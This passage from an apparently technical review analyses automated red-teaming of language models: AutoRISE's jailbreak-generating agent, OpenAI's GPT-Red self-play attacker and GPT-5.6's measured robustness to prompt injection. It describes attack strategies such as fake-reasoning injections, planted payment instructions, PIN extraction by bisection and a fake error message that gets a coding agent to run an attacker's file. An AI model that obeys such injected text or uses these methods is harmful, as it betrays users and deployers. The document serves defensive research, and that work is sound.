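Gautam and colleagues, at Microsoft, let the search change the method of attack as well as the text. In AutoRISE, a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks. The program contains the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing which technique to use on which target. In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last run, forms a guess about why attacks worked or failed, edits the program and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. The score is

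$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,d + 0.1\,n + 0.1\,c_{\text{harm}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{target}}$$

where r is the success rate, d measures how different the attacks are from one another, n is the share of attacks unlike those of the last three cycles, and the two c terms measure how many kinds of harm and how many targets the attacks cover. Suppose one program succeeds 85% of the time with d = 0.2 and n = 0.1, and another succeeds 78% of the time with d = 0.4 and n = 0.5. With equal coverage, the second scores 0.018 higher, so the agent would prefer it despite its lower success rate.

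Gautam and colleagues tested whether editing the program helps by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. Over the last 13 cycles, the version that could only change numerical settings averaged 46% success. The version that could also add new prompt templates averaged 64%, and the one that could rewrite anything averaged 79%. The latter two had almost equal best cycles, at 83% and 85%, so being able to rewrite the program mainly kept the success rate from falling back. The test covered only GPT-4.1, which is not a strong target.

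They then collected the best 200 attacks from each of two longer runs. The Standard set comes from a run against four models of medium difficulty, and the Frontier set from a run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to break. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of both sets and of JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight older prompt collections, on five models that neither run had attacked.

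| Target | JBDistill-Bench | Standard | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0 | 88.0 | 43.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6 | 65.0 | 41.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| **Mean** | **23.0** | **40.0** | **35.7** |

The headline gain of 17.0 points comes from the Standard set, and it falls to 8.5 points without GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model that the agent attacked during the search. The Frontier set has a lower mean but does better than the Standard set on three of the five models, which suggests that searching against harder targets produces more general attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in human attacks. The 44 attacks in their benchmark that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

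The two AutoRISE runs together cost $116. Almost anyone can afford such a search, so a developer should assume that attackers run them. The attacks are unreliable, though. When Gautam and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

### Goals left out of training

A trained attacker is more useful if it also works on goals it wasn't trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA built an attacker that takes a written description of its goal, such as generating malware or leaking data through a web address. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker, a small open model (Qwen3-8B), then trains on these. It gets a low reward for output with no readable attack, a slightly higher one for an attack that fails, and a high one for an attack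 that succeeds.

The experiment kept some goals out of training and scored attacks on them with separate detection programs that training had not used. This way, an attacker could not do well merely by learning the training judge's mistakes. The trained attackers beat the original Qwen3-8B on these goals too. Because the targets were small open models, the result is better evidence that the skill carries over between goals than that it would work against a leading model.

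### The rules GPT-Red plays by

GPT-Red applies the same ideas with far more computation. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 products. The work mostly concerns prompt injection but also covers jailbreaks.

In an indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red may edit only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one search result when the defending agent searches the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the agent is making slides. It can't edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the text it will replace.

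These limits match those of a plausible outsider, such as someone who controls a web page, but GPT-Red gets better feedback than most outsiders would. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did in response, and it often gets the probability of each token the defender produced.

GPT-Red tests its draft attacks with a tool called defender_model. It writes an attack to a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool places the attack in the scenario, runs the defender and returns the results. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many variants at once. In one scenario, the defender had to keep a PIN secret. GPT-Red found the PIN by dividing the possible PINs into groups, working out which group contained the right one, and then dividing that group again. With ten groups each time,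 this method needs four answers from the defender to find a four-digit PIN.

Wallace and colleagues compared this kind of search with independent attempts, using a model with no special training as an attacker. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could revise its drafts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

### The self-play loop

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

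1. The system picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool call, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. It gives GPT-Red the information that the rules allow.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
4. The system checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
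5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system calculates the rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

The defender is also rewarded for completing the user's task, because otherwise it could win by giving up whenever it read something unusual. OpenAI made most of the scenarios from ordinary training tasks, such as web research or programming, by letting the attacker edit one part of the input. New kinds of tasks are therefore fairly easy to add as agents learn to do them.

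The validity check in step 4 keeps GPT-Red within the threat model. Programs and language models check, for instance, that a fake tool response has the right format and isn't too long. An image that replaces a real document must still contain the facts needed for the user's task. For jailbreaks, the check rejects requests to translate forbidden material already in the prompt, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

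In separate, controlled runs with a different model in place of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues studied how the attacker and defender develop. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dropped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions early on and found more complex attacks later, including one that imitates the defender's reasoning. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

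### Many defenders

Early experiments with a single defender often ended in mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that using many defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks, pushes the attacker to search for weaknesses specific to each one.

Suppose, for example, that there are three defenders and three attacks, and each attack works 80% of the time on a different defender and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds in (80 + 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 33% of rounds. One that first finds out which defender it faces and then picks the matching attack succeeds in 80%. The attacker therefore has a reason to use varied attacks, even without a separate reward for variety.

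To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on those defenders, which shows that the attacker had adapted them to particular models. But the method can't produce variety where the defenders share a weakness, because once one attack works on all of them, training again gives the attacker little reward for finding another. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks vary within a single scenario is also weaker, since it comes from reading the attacks rather than measuring how much they vary.

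### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the 2025 contest and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The two percentages below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper. The paper charts GPT-5.5's results but gives no figures in its text, so the table describes them in words.

| Attacker | Success against GPT-5.1 |
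|---|---|
| Human participants | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one attack without testing it | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | Substantially higher |
| GPT-Red with the query tool | 84% |

The 13% is more likely an average over individual human attacks than the share of contest scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that share for the contest itself, and the lowest for any model was 35.1%, for Claude Opus 4.5. The share for GPT-5.1 must have been at least as high, unless OpenAI's version uses a different selection of scenarios. If the 13% is an average, it compares GPT-Red's final attack, chosen after many tests, with a typical human attack, and doesn't show whether GPT-Red did better than all the participants together.

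Other differences also favor GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 was added to the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent hide the attack from its user, a condition that OpenAI doesn't mention in its comparison. And GPT-Red was trained against OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5, which probably included GPT-5.1, whereas participants faced models under random false names.

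An average also hides the disproportionate influence that a few skilled participants had on the contest's results. One person created the most widely successful template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. It worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Nasr and colleagues that people beat an automated search, because their count credited people with every case that at least one participant broke. GPT-Red is almost certainly more productive than an average participant, and developers need that productivity to generate training data. It is still unknown whether GPT-Red would find more than a team of experts with the same access and number of attempts. An outside group would be better placed than OpenAI to test this.

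The comparison with GPT-5.5 on data-theft tasks is cleaner, because both attackers used the same tools. The target was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it had learned from the others. GPT-Red had not been trained on these tasks or to work this way. In three runs each, both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, the difference shows what the extra training added. However, the test covered only ten tasks and used a small model as the target.

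GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Attacks developed in simulation can therefore work on a deployed agent, although this simulation closely matched the real system.

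### What counts as a new attack

Developers of these systems often call the attacks they find "novel", which can mean at least three things. A new wording uses a known trick in different text. A new strategy gets the model to comply for a different reason, while the attacker's access and goal stay the same. A new threat model changes the access, the goal or the definition of success. A new strategy is roughly equivalent to a new attack type in work on images, and a new wording to another example of a known type.

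AutoRISE's novelty score measures only wording. A prompt counts as novel if its similarity to every prompt from the last three cycles is below 0.85. A known attack technique therefore qualifies if it is reworded enough, and an identical prompt can qualify if it last appeared more than three cycles earlier.

The table sorts the main finds by this scheme.

| Find | System | What is new |
|---|---|---|
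| Text that imitates the defender's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Strategy, though people found it too |
| False data that marks a message as coming from an administrator | GPT-Red | Wording, since posing as an authority is an old trick |
| A realistic receipt with a malicious web address | GPT-Red | Wording, in a medium that the designers had provided |
| Eight formats such as sworn testimony and incident reports | AutoRISE | Wording, from combinations of techniques supplied at the start |
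| A cipher that the target learns from examples, and a long series of harmless examples before the request | AutoRISE | Little, since both develop known techniques |

The last two techniques AutoRISE found produced 97% of the successful attacks in the Frontier run. Gautam and colleagues say the agent invented them, but the starting program already included encoding tricks and misleading examples, and the agent's instructions contained hints about strategies for frontier models. In 2024, Anil and colleagues had already published the attack that uses a long series of examples. In the Standard run, 90% of the successes came from techniques supplied at the start.

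The strongest candidate for a new strategy is imitating the model's reasoning. The attacker plants text that looks like the private notes a reasoning model writes before it answers, and the model treats the text as its own conclusions. OpenAI says these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, but acknowledge that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it concurrently (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026).

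People probably came up with fake reasoning as an attack before OpenAI's GPT-Red or its forerunners used it. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes Ye and a colleague presenting it at the end of a contest that OpenAI sponsored. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the Munich research center MCML, shows that rankings were out by 27 August 2025, while OpenAI dates GPT-Red's forerunners to the six months before July 2026. Fake reasoning was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their contest, succeeding 4.3% of the time.

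Ye and colleagues also worked out why fake reasoning succeeds. On a standard set of harmful requests, absurd arguments worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning in a neutral style but kept the argument, success dropped from 61% to 10%. The target seems to identify its own reasoning by how the text sounds and to largely ignore the markers that show where the text came from. Earlier attacks had imitated system instructions and previous answers, so whether fake reasoning counts as a new family of attack or part of an old one depends on how broadly the families are defined, as it does for the attack families used to test defenses.

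Who found an attack first matters little for judging a defense. Fake reasoning was probably absent from GPT-5.1's training either way, because OpenAI trained that model before it added attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners to its training. The order of discovery does matter for the claim that machines find attacks people would miss, which this example doesn't support.

None of the discoveries in the table is a new threat model, and GPT-Red's training makes one very unlikely. The system chooses where the attack goes and what its goal is before GPT-Red starts, and the validity check gives no reward for anything outside the rules. If GPT-Red discovered that it could tamper with a file everyone believed to be safe, it would get no reward for the attack. This rule is sensible for training, because such attacks are usually cheating, but it leaves the search for new threat models to people. Padmakumar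 and colleagues' attacker can pursue a new goal, but only after someone has written it down. In the 2025 contest, too, the organizers added the requirement that the agent hide the attack.

Wallace and colleagues write that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The goal in the 2021 paper was robustness to attacks with unknown specifications. GPT-Red can search for unknown attacks once somebody has specified what the attacker may do, but it can't supply a specification that its designers didn't think of.

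## Training on machine-found attacks and measuring what carries over

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material for the models it sells. GPT-5.6 was the first of these models to train on attacks from the finished version of GPT-Red. It was released in July 2026 in three versions: Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection much better than its predecessors, even on attacks and tasks kept out of its training. But on an outside benchmark, Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5.

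### How an attack becomes training material

In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp. An attacker controls one search result and writes it to look like the model's own notes, including a requirement that the PDF tell parents to wire their fees to a certain account. GPT-5.1 put the payment instruction in the PDF, while GPT-5.6 recognized the injection and ignored it.

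Reinforcement learning can teach this behavior without anyone writing a model answer. The system runs the task several times, rewards the runs that produce the agenda without the payment line, and makes the behavior in those runs more likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, each run is compared with the others on the same task:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the reward of run g, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the model resists an attack in three runs out of four, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the three successes get +0.58 each and the failure gets −1.73, so training mostly pushes the model away from what it did in the failed run. If it resists all four times, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

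The formula shows that a small, fixed set of attacks teaches the model nothing more once it resists all of them, even if a slightly different attack would succeed. Training on such a set can also reward a narrow rule as much as a general one. If every training attack poses as a message from an administrator, the model can earn full reward by distrusting administrators, without learning to ignore instructions in web pages. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that attacks collected from people, untrained models or real incidents are too few, so models overfit to their patterns.

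A trained attacker model can keep supplying attacks that sometimes succeed against the current model. OpenAI had already used this approach for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. After automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI gave the agent a newly trained model.

### Three attackers compared

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker itself has to learn. They trained a small GPT-5-series model on direct prompt injections, in which a developer's message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a user message to make the model break it. The defender trained against one of three attackers:

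- a frozen model, prompted to write attacks;
- the same kind of frozen model, able to test its drafts on the defender;
- an attacker that learned along with the defender through self-play.

Self-play improved results on held-out tests fastest and produced the most robust defender at the end. This fits the explanation above, since a frozen attacker has a limited range of attacks and cannot develop new ones once the defender learns to resist them.

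The held-out tests probably favored self-play, though, because a defender that has practiced against a trained attacker has an advantage on tests written by similar attackers. Four of the six sets of direct injections that the paper describes for its evaluations consist entirely of attacks collected from trained attackers. A fifth mixes attacks from self-play, frozen attackers and repeated sampling. Only TensorTrust, a set of attacks that people wrote in an online game, comes from outside the project.

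GPT-5.6's training also differed from this experiment. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-Red against earlier models before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6. The comparison therefore supports using a trained attacker, but it doesn't directly test the procedure that produced GPT-5.6.

### What GPT-5.6 had not seen

Wallace and colleagues kept five kinds of material out of training to measure robustness to indirect injections.

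| Test | What was unseen | What was familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks | The individual attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | Above 50% resisted, and up to 89%, across the first three tests |
| One dataset from each domain, such as web search | The tasks and the attacks on them | The attacker and the domain | As above |
| All of agentic coding | The whole domain of attacked tasks | The attacker | As above |
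| A new automated run of the 2025 contest | The scenarios, the goals and the attacks, which GPT-Red adapted to each model | The attacker | Below 4% attack success per attempt |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | The attackers and their texts | Many of the strategies, which were public | 100% resisted after one grading correction |

OpenAI divided the attacks for the first test by how often each one succeeded against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split, but both halves came from the same attacker and probably share many of its strategies. Some of the top-ranked attacks may also have exploited quirks of the model used for the ranking, which would make them weaker against other models. That can't fully explain GPT-5.6's robustness, because its robustness rose during training.

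The second and third tests change the tasks. In the second, OpenAI left out one dataset from every major domain, and in the third it excluded all attacks on coding agents. The third is more informative because an injection in a coding task can look like routine tool output. In one published example, the attacker's text looked like an error message about a missing step in a project's check script. That step would have downloaded and run the attacker's file. GPT-5.5 added the step, but GPT-5.6 ran the checks without it.

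The paper's text gives only the range for the first three tests, and a model that resists 89% of attacks is much more robust than one that resists barely half. Wallace and colleagues warn that mislabeled and ambiguous cases sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%, but they don't say how many there are. Even with some allowance for them, GPT-5.6 must fail fairly often on at least one of these tests.

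None of the five tests uses a threat model that was absent from training. In OpenAI's own tests, the attacker always controls a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, as in training. These tests don't cover an attacker who plants matching instructions in an email and a calendar entry so that each seems to confirm the other.

### Counting by attempt

Only the automated contest run lets the attacker react to the finished model. GPT-Red, with access to the query tool, attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward, and its success rate fell with each model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures OpenAI added to its documentation in August: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

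These figures and GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 measure different things. The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of times the attacker queried the defender. If GPT-Red needs 25 queries to break each scenario and then stops, its success rate is 100% per scenario but 4% per query.

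The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that a rate of about 3.8% adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so the true figure is probably lower. To judge the risk, a company using GPT-5.6 would need to know what share of scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke.

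Wallace and colleagues note that their test also exaggerates the danger by attacking the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards that surround it in a product.

### Old attacks by people

GPT-5.6 resisted all but one of the human attacks from the 2025 contest, and a person judged that the automatic grader had wrongly counted that one as a success. This shows that training on machine-written attacks didn't leave the model open to human-written ones, which was a risk because models easily overfit to the style of their training attacks.

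This result is weak evidence of what people could do now. The participants wrote these texts to beat the models of late 2025, and nobody revised them after they failed against GPT-5.6. The texts may also have been fairly easy to resist already. In OpenAI's rebuilt version of the contest, human attacks succeeded only 13% of the time against GPT-5.1, which was trained without GPT-Red or its forerunners.

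Scores on other known attacks suggest the same. OpenAI's system card reports the percentage of attacks resisted in two sets of injections. One set targets connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and a harder set targets web search and function calls.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
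| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

GPT-5.5 already had a perfect score on connectors, so that test can't show whether GPT-Red helped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the documentation for a version of Sol released in August, again reports a connector score of 100% and gives no score for the harder set. Scores on the harder set can still improve, but without one for GPT-5.5, we can't tell how much of the last gain came with GPT-5.6.

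OpenAI's sources also differ on which model was first trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners. Wallace and colleagues name GPT-5.2 in the paper, but OpenAI names GPT-5.3 in the announcement. The connector score rose by 32 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the largest gain in that column. If the announcement is right, that gain came from ordinary robustness training.

### Direct injections and refusals

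Sol does even better against direct injections, failing on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On the hardest direct benchmark, it fails a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Robustness to fake reasoning, which is text that imitates the model's private notes, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

Fake reasoning was no longer an unseen attack by then, because OpenAI's attackers had found it and their attacks had gone into training. The improvement shows that a developer can repair a known weakness and that the repair also works against new wordings of the attack. But the improvement can't all be credited to GPT-Red, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much besides their robustness training.

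Sol's failure rate is about 75 times higher for indirect injections than for direct ones. Part of the difference may come from how familiar the tests are. The direct test uses an updated version of OpenAI's training environments, with similar tasks and a better grader, whereas the indirect test uses scenarios modeled on a contest that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Indirect injections may also be harder to resist, because an agent has to use the information in a web page while ignoring the instructions in it. The published results don't show how much each factor contributes.

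A model could get all these scores by refusing anything unusual. The reward for finishing the user's task is meant to prevent this. OpenAI says in its announcement that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and found its normal capabilities unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives a refusal rate. A useful refusal rate would measure how often the model ignores legitimate instructions in documents, such as the steps in an attached recipe that the user has asked it to follow.

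### The attacker didn't get the last move

The main objection to these results is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. The tests on human attacks and TensorTrust partly address this, but those attacks are old, fixed texts. The automated contest run addresses it better, because GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them.

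However, GPT-Red could revise only its drafts during the test. GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI had not updated GPT-Red's weights against GPT-5.6. The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly during self-play, so a rate below 4% could reflect a moment when the defender was ahead.

OpenAI's announcement gives some support to this reading. OpenAI reports that further self-play has uncovered new threats that can break existing models, and that training on them has again improved robustness. It sees this cycle, in which better defenders produce better attackers and vice versa, as the point of the method. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but each published success rate then depends on which attacker was used and when.

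Two further tests would provide more evidence. OpenAI could continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and report how far the attack success rate recovers. Someone else could train an attacker from a different company's model, which would not have been used in GPT-5.6's training and might use different strategies.

OpenAI measured its own model, so it also chose the scenarios, the grader and the way of counting. A test by someone with no stake in the result is still needed. In OpenAI's defense, nobody else could have run most of these tests, because they require the records of what went into training and GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps private so that criminals can't use it. OpenAI also published hold-outs on which its model does far from perfectly.

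### An outside benchmark

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The quoted passage, which appears to come from Anthropic, compares the company's Claude models with their rivals. It gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

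The table sets these results beside OpenAI's own. All figures are percentages of attack success, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections, per attempt | – | 3.77 | 3.32 | 2.94 |
| Known attacks on search and function calls | – | 9.0 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.8 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 43.9 |

The attack success rate fell by only 0.8 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol. If training on GPT-Red's attacks had made the model generally more resistant to indirect injections, the drop should have been larger. This suggests that the latest and most expensive round of machine-found attacks added little protection against these injections. Earlier rounds may still have helped, since GPT-5.5 had itself trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners.

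The order of the three GPT-5.6 models is also reversed. Luna does best against GPT-Red and worst on the outside benchmark, where attackers beat it more than twice as often as they beat Sol. The differences in GPT-Red's success rates are small and could be noise, but the differences on the outside benchmark are large, and a customer could not have predicted them from the GPT-Red results. One possible explanation is that the smaller models learned GPT-Red's patterns as well as Sol did but learned less of the general rule.

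Ambiguous test cases can't explain Sol's 20.0%, because Claude Opus 5 was at 2.0% on the same benchmark. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. (With independent attempts, 3.1% would grow to 38% over 15 tries, almost twice the measured 20.0%, so the 44% calculated above for GPT-Red is probably too high as well.)

This is only one benchmark, and the quoted passage omits who ran it, how many attacks it contains and how the attacker chose them. Anthropic may have trained its models on similar material. That possibility casts less doubt on the comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5 than on the one between Sol and Opus 5, because Anthropic has no obvious way to favor one OpenAI model over another.

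A brief search found no independent replication of OpenAI's hold-out tests, though it didn't cover every institute report or competition. OpenAI had outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, examine GPT-5.6, but the system card lists their safeguard tests under jailbreaks and misuse, not prompt injection.

### No visible gain against jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 in an OpenAI test where simulated attackers probe the model over several messages and change tactics as they go. OpenAI calls the results directional because the test is still changing. It also relies on separate classifiers to stop many jailbreaks that get past the model.

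Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several messages and on attacks through images. The attacks it generated for GPT-5.6 were prompt injections. So robustness improved where OpenAI had concentrated its search and stayed roughly level elsewhere. It isn't surprising that the gain didn't carry over, because a model can learn to ignore instructions from a web page without getting better at deciding which of its user's requests to refuse.

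### Smaller studies of co-training

Two academic-scale studies from 2026 trained an attacker and a defender together on jailbreaks and published results on outside benchmarks. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, which judges the answers and also learns during training. The attacker starts from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. It loses reward when its attacks resemble its earlier successes, and it has to attack several models from different families. The defender gets −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe answer that helps the user, so refusing everything doesn't earn the top score.

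After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The model's results in coding, science and mathematics hardly changed, but those tests don't measure how it responds to harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where excessive caution usually appears.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft did test for that in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, against attackers of two sizes, switching between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps. The table also includes AdvGame, a co-training method from 2025. All figures are percentages.

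| Test | Original model | 7B attacker | 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks succeeding | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| WildGuardTest, attacks succeeding | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, attacks succeeding | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 | 8.5 |
| DAN, attacks succeeding | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 10.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
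| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 81.2 |

The benefits of co-training carried over to every benchmark, but unevenly. Attacks on WildGuardTest almost stopped working, while those in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules, still succeeded 24.0% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, so the defender was trained on little else. Defenses can therefore overfit to machine-generated attacks as they do to small attack sets, since a program that can generate any number of attacks may still generate only a few kinds.

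They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's wording varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They conclude that the attacker probably needs a reward for new strategies. They also suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources and training against several defenders, which OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender on all four benchmarks, although the 1.7-point gain on DAN is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, which was 5.8 points. The larger attacker also made the defender more cautious. The defender refused 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 0.8% for the original model, so some of its extra robustness probably came from refusing more.

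A strong attacker matters most at the start of training. When Bullwinkel and colleagues began with an untrained attacker, the defender soon resisted nearly everything, and neither model could learn much from the failed attacks. Starting with a trained attacker lowered the average attack success rate from 29.4% to 22.9% on DAN and from 32.1% to 21.8% on WildJailbreak, but these differences are uncertain because each version was run only three times.

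All these figures come from tests with fixed prompts. AttentionSwitch's failure rate almost tripled when attackers could respond to the defended model, and these defenders' failure rates might rise as much. Publishing the trained models would let other researchers test this by training new attackers against them.

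## Detecting an unknown attack and updating the defense

A developer who trains a model on machine-found attacks before release should still expect some later attack to get through. The harm depends on whether anyone notices the attack and how quickly the developer can repair the defense. Detection was one of the two goals in the 2021 paper's summary figure. New kinds of attack are hard to detect because the developer has no examples of them and has to build the detector using ordinary inputs or other attacks.

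### Rejecting inputs the classifier is unsure about

A classifier gives each possible label a confidence, and a simple detector rejects any picture whose highest confidence is below a threshold. Ordinary adversarial training makes this harder, because it teaches the model to be confident about attacked pictures too. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead taught a model to become less confident as the change to a picture grows. For a change δ, the model learns to output

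$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

where onehot(y) puts all the confidence on the correct label and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a change of one tenth of the limit ε gives λ ≈ 0.35 and a target confidence of about 41% in the correct label. At half the limit, the target is almost exactly 10% for every class. The model should then stay unsure about larger changes and other attack types, since nothing in training teaches it to be confident about them.

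Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean pictures that the model labels correctly. Their adaptive attacks tried to get past the threshold by searching for the wrong label with the highest confidence. The table gives error rates, in percent, among pictures that an attacker can get past the threshold. Both models trained only on L∞ noise and could reject pictures. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

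| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, calibrated | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise, training limit | 62.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| L∞ noise, twice that limit | 93.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| L2 noise | 98.4 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| L1 noise | 98.4 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 |
| Free changes to a few pixels | 74.4 | 23.0 | 73.6 | 3.5 |
| Free changes to a three-pixel border | 78.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 3.7 |

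Calibration greatly reduced errors under most of the unseen attacks. It also lowered the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures that passed the threshold from 15.5% to 6.7%. But more than half of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked, and the tests didn't include any optimized attacks that warp the picture.

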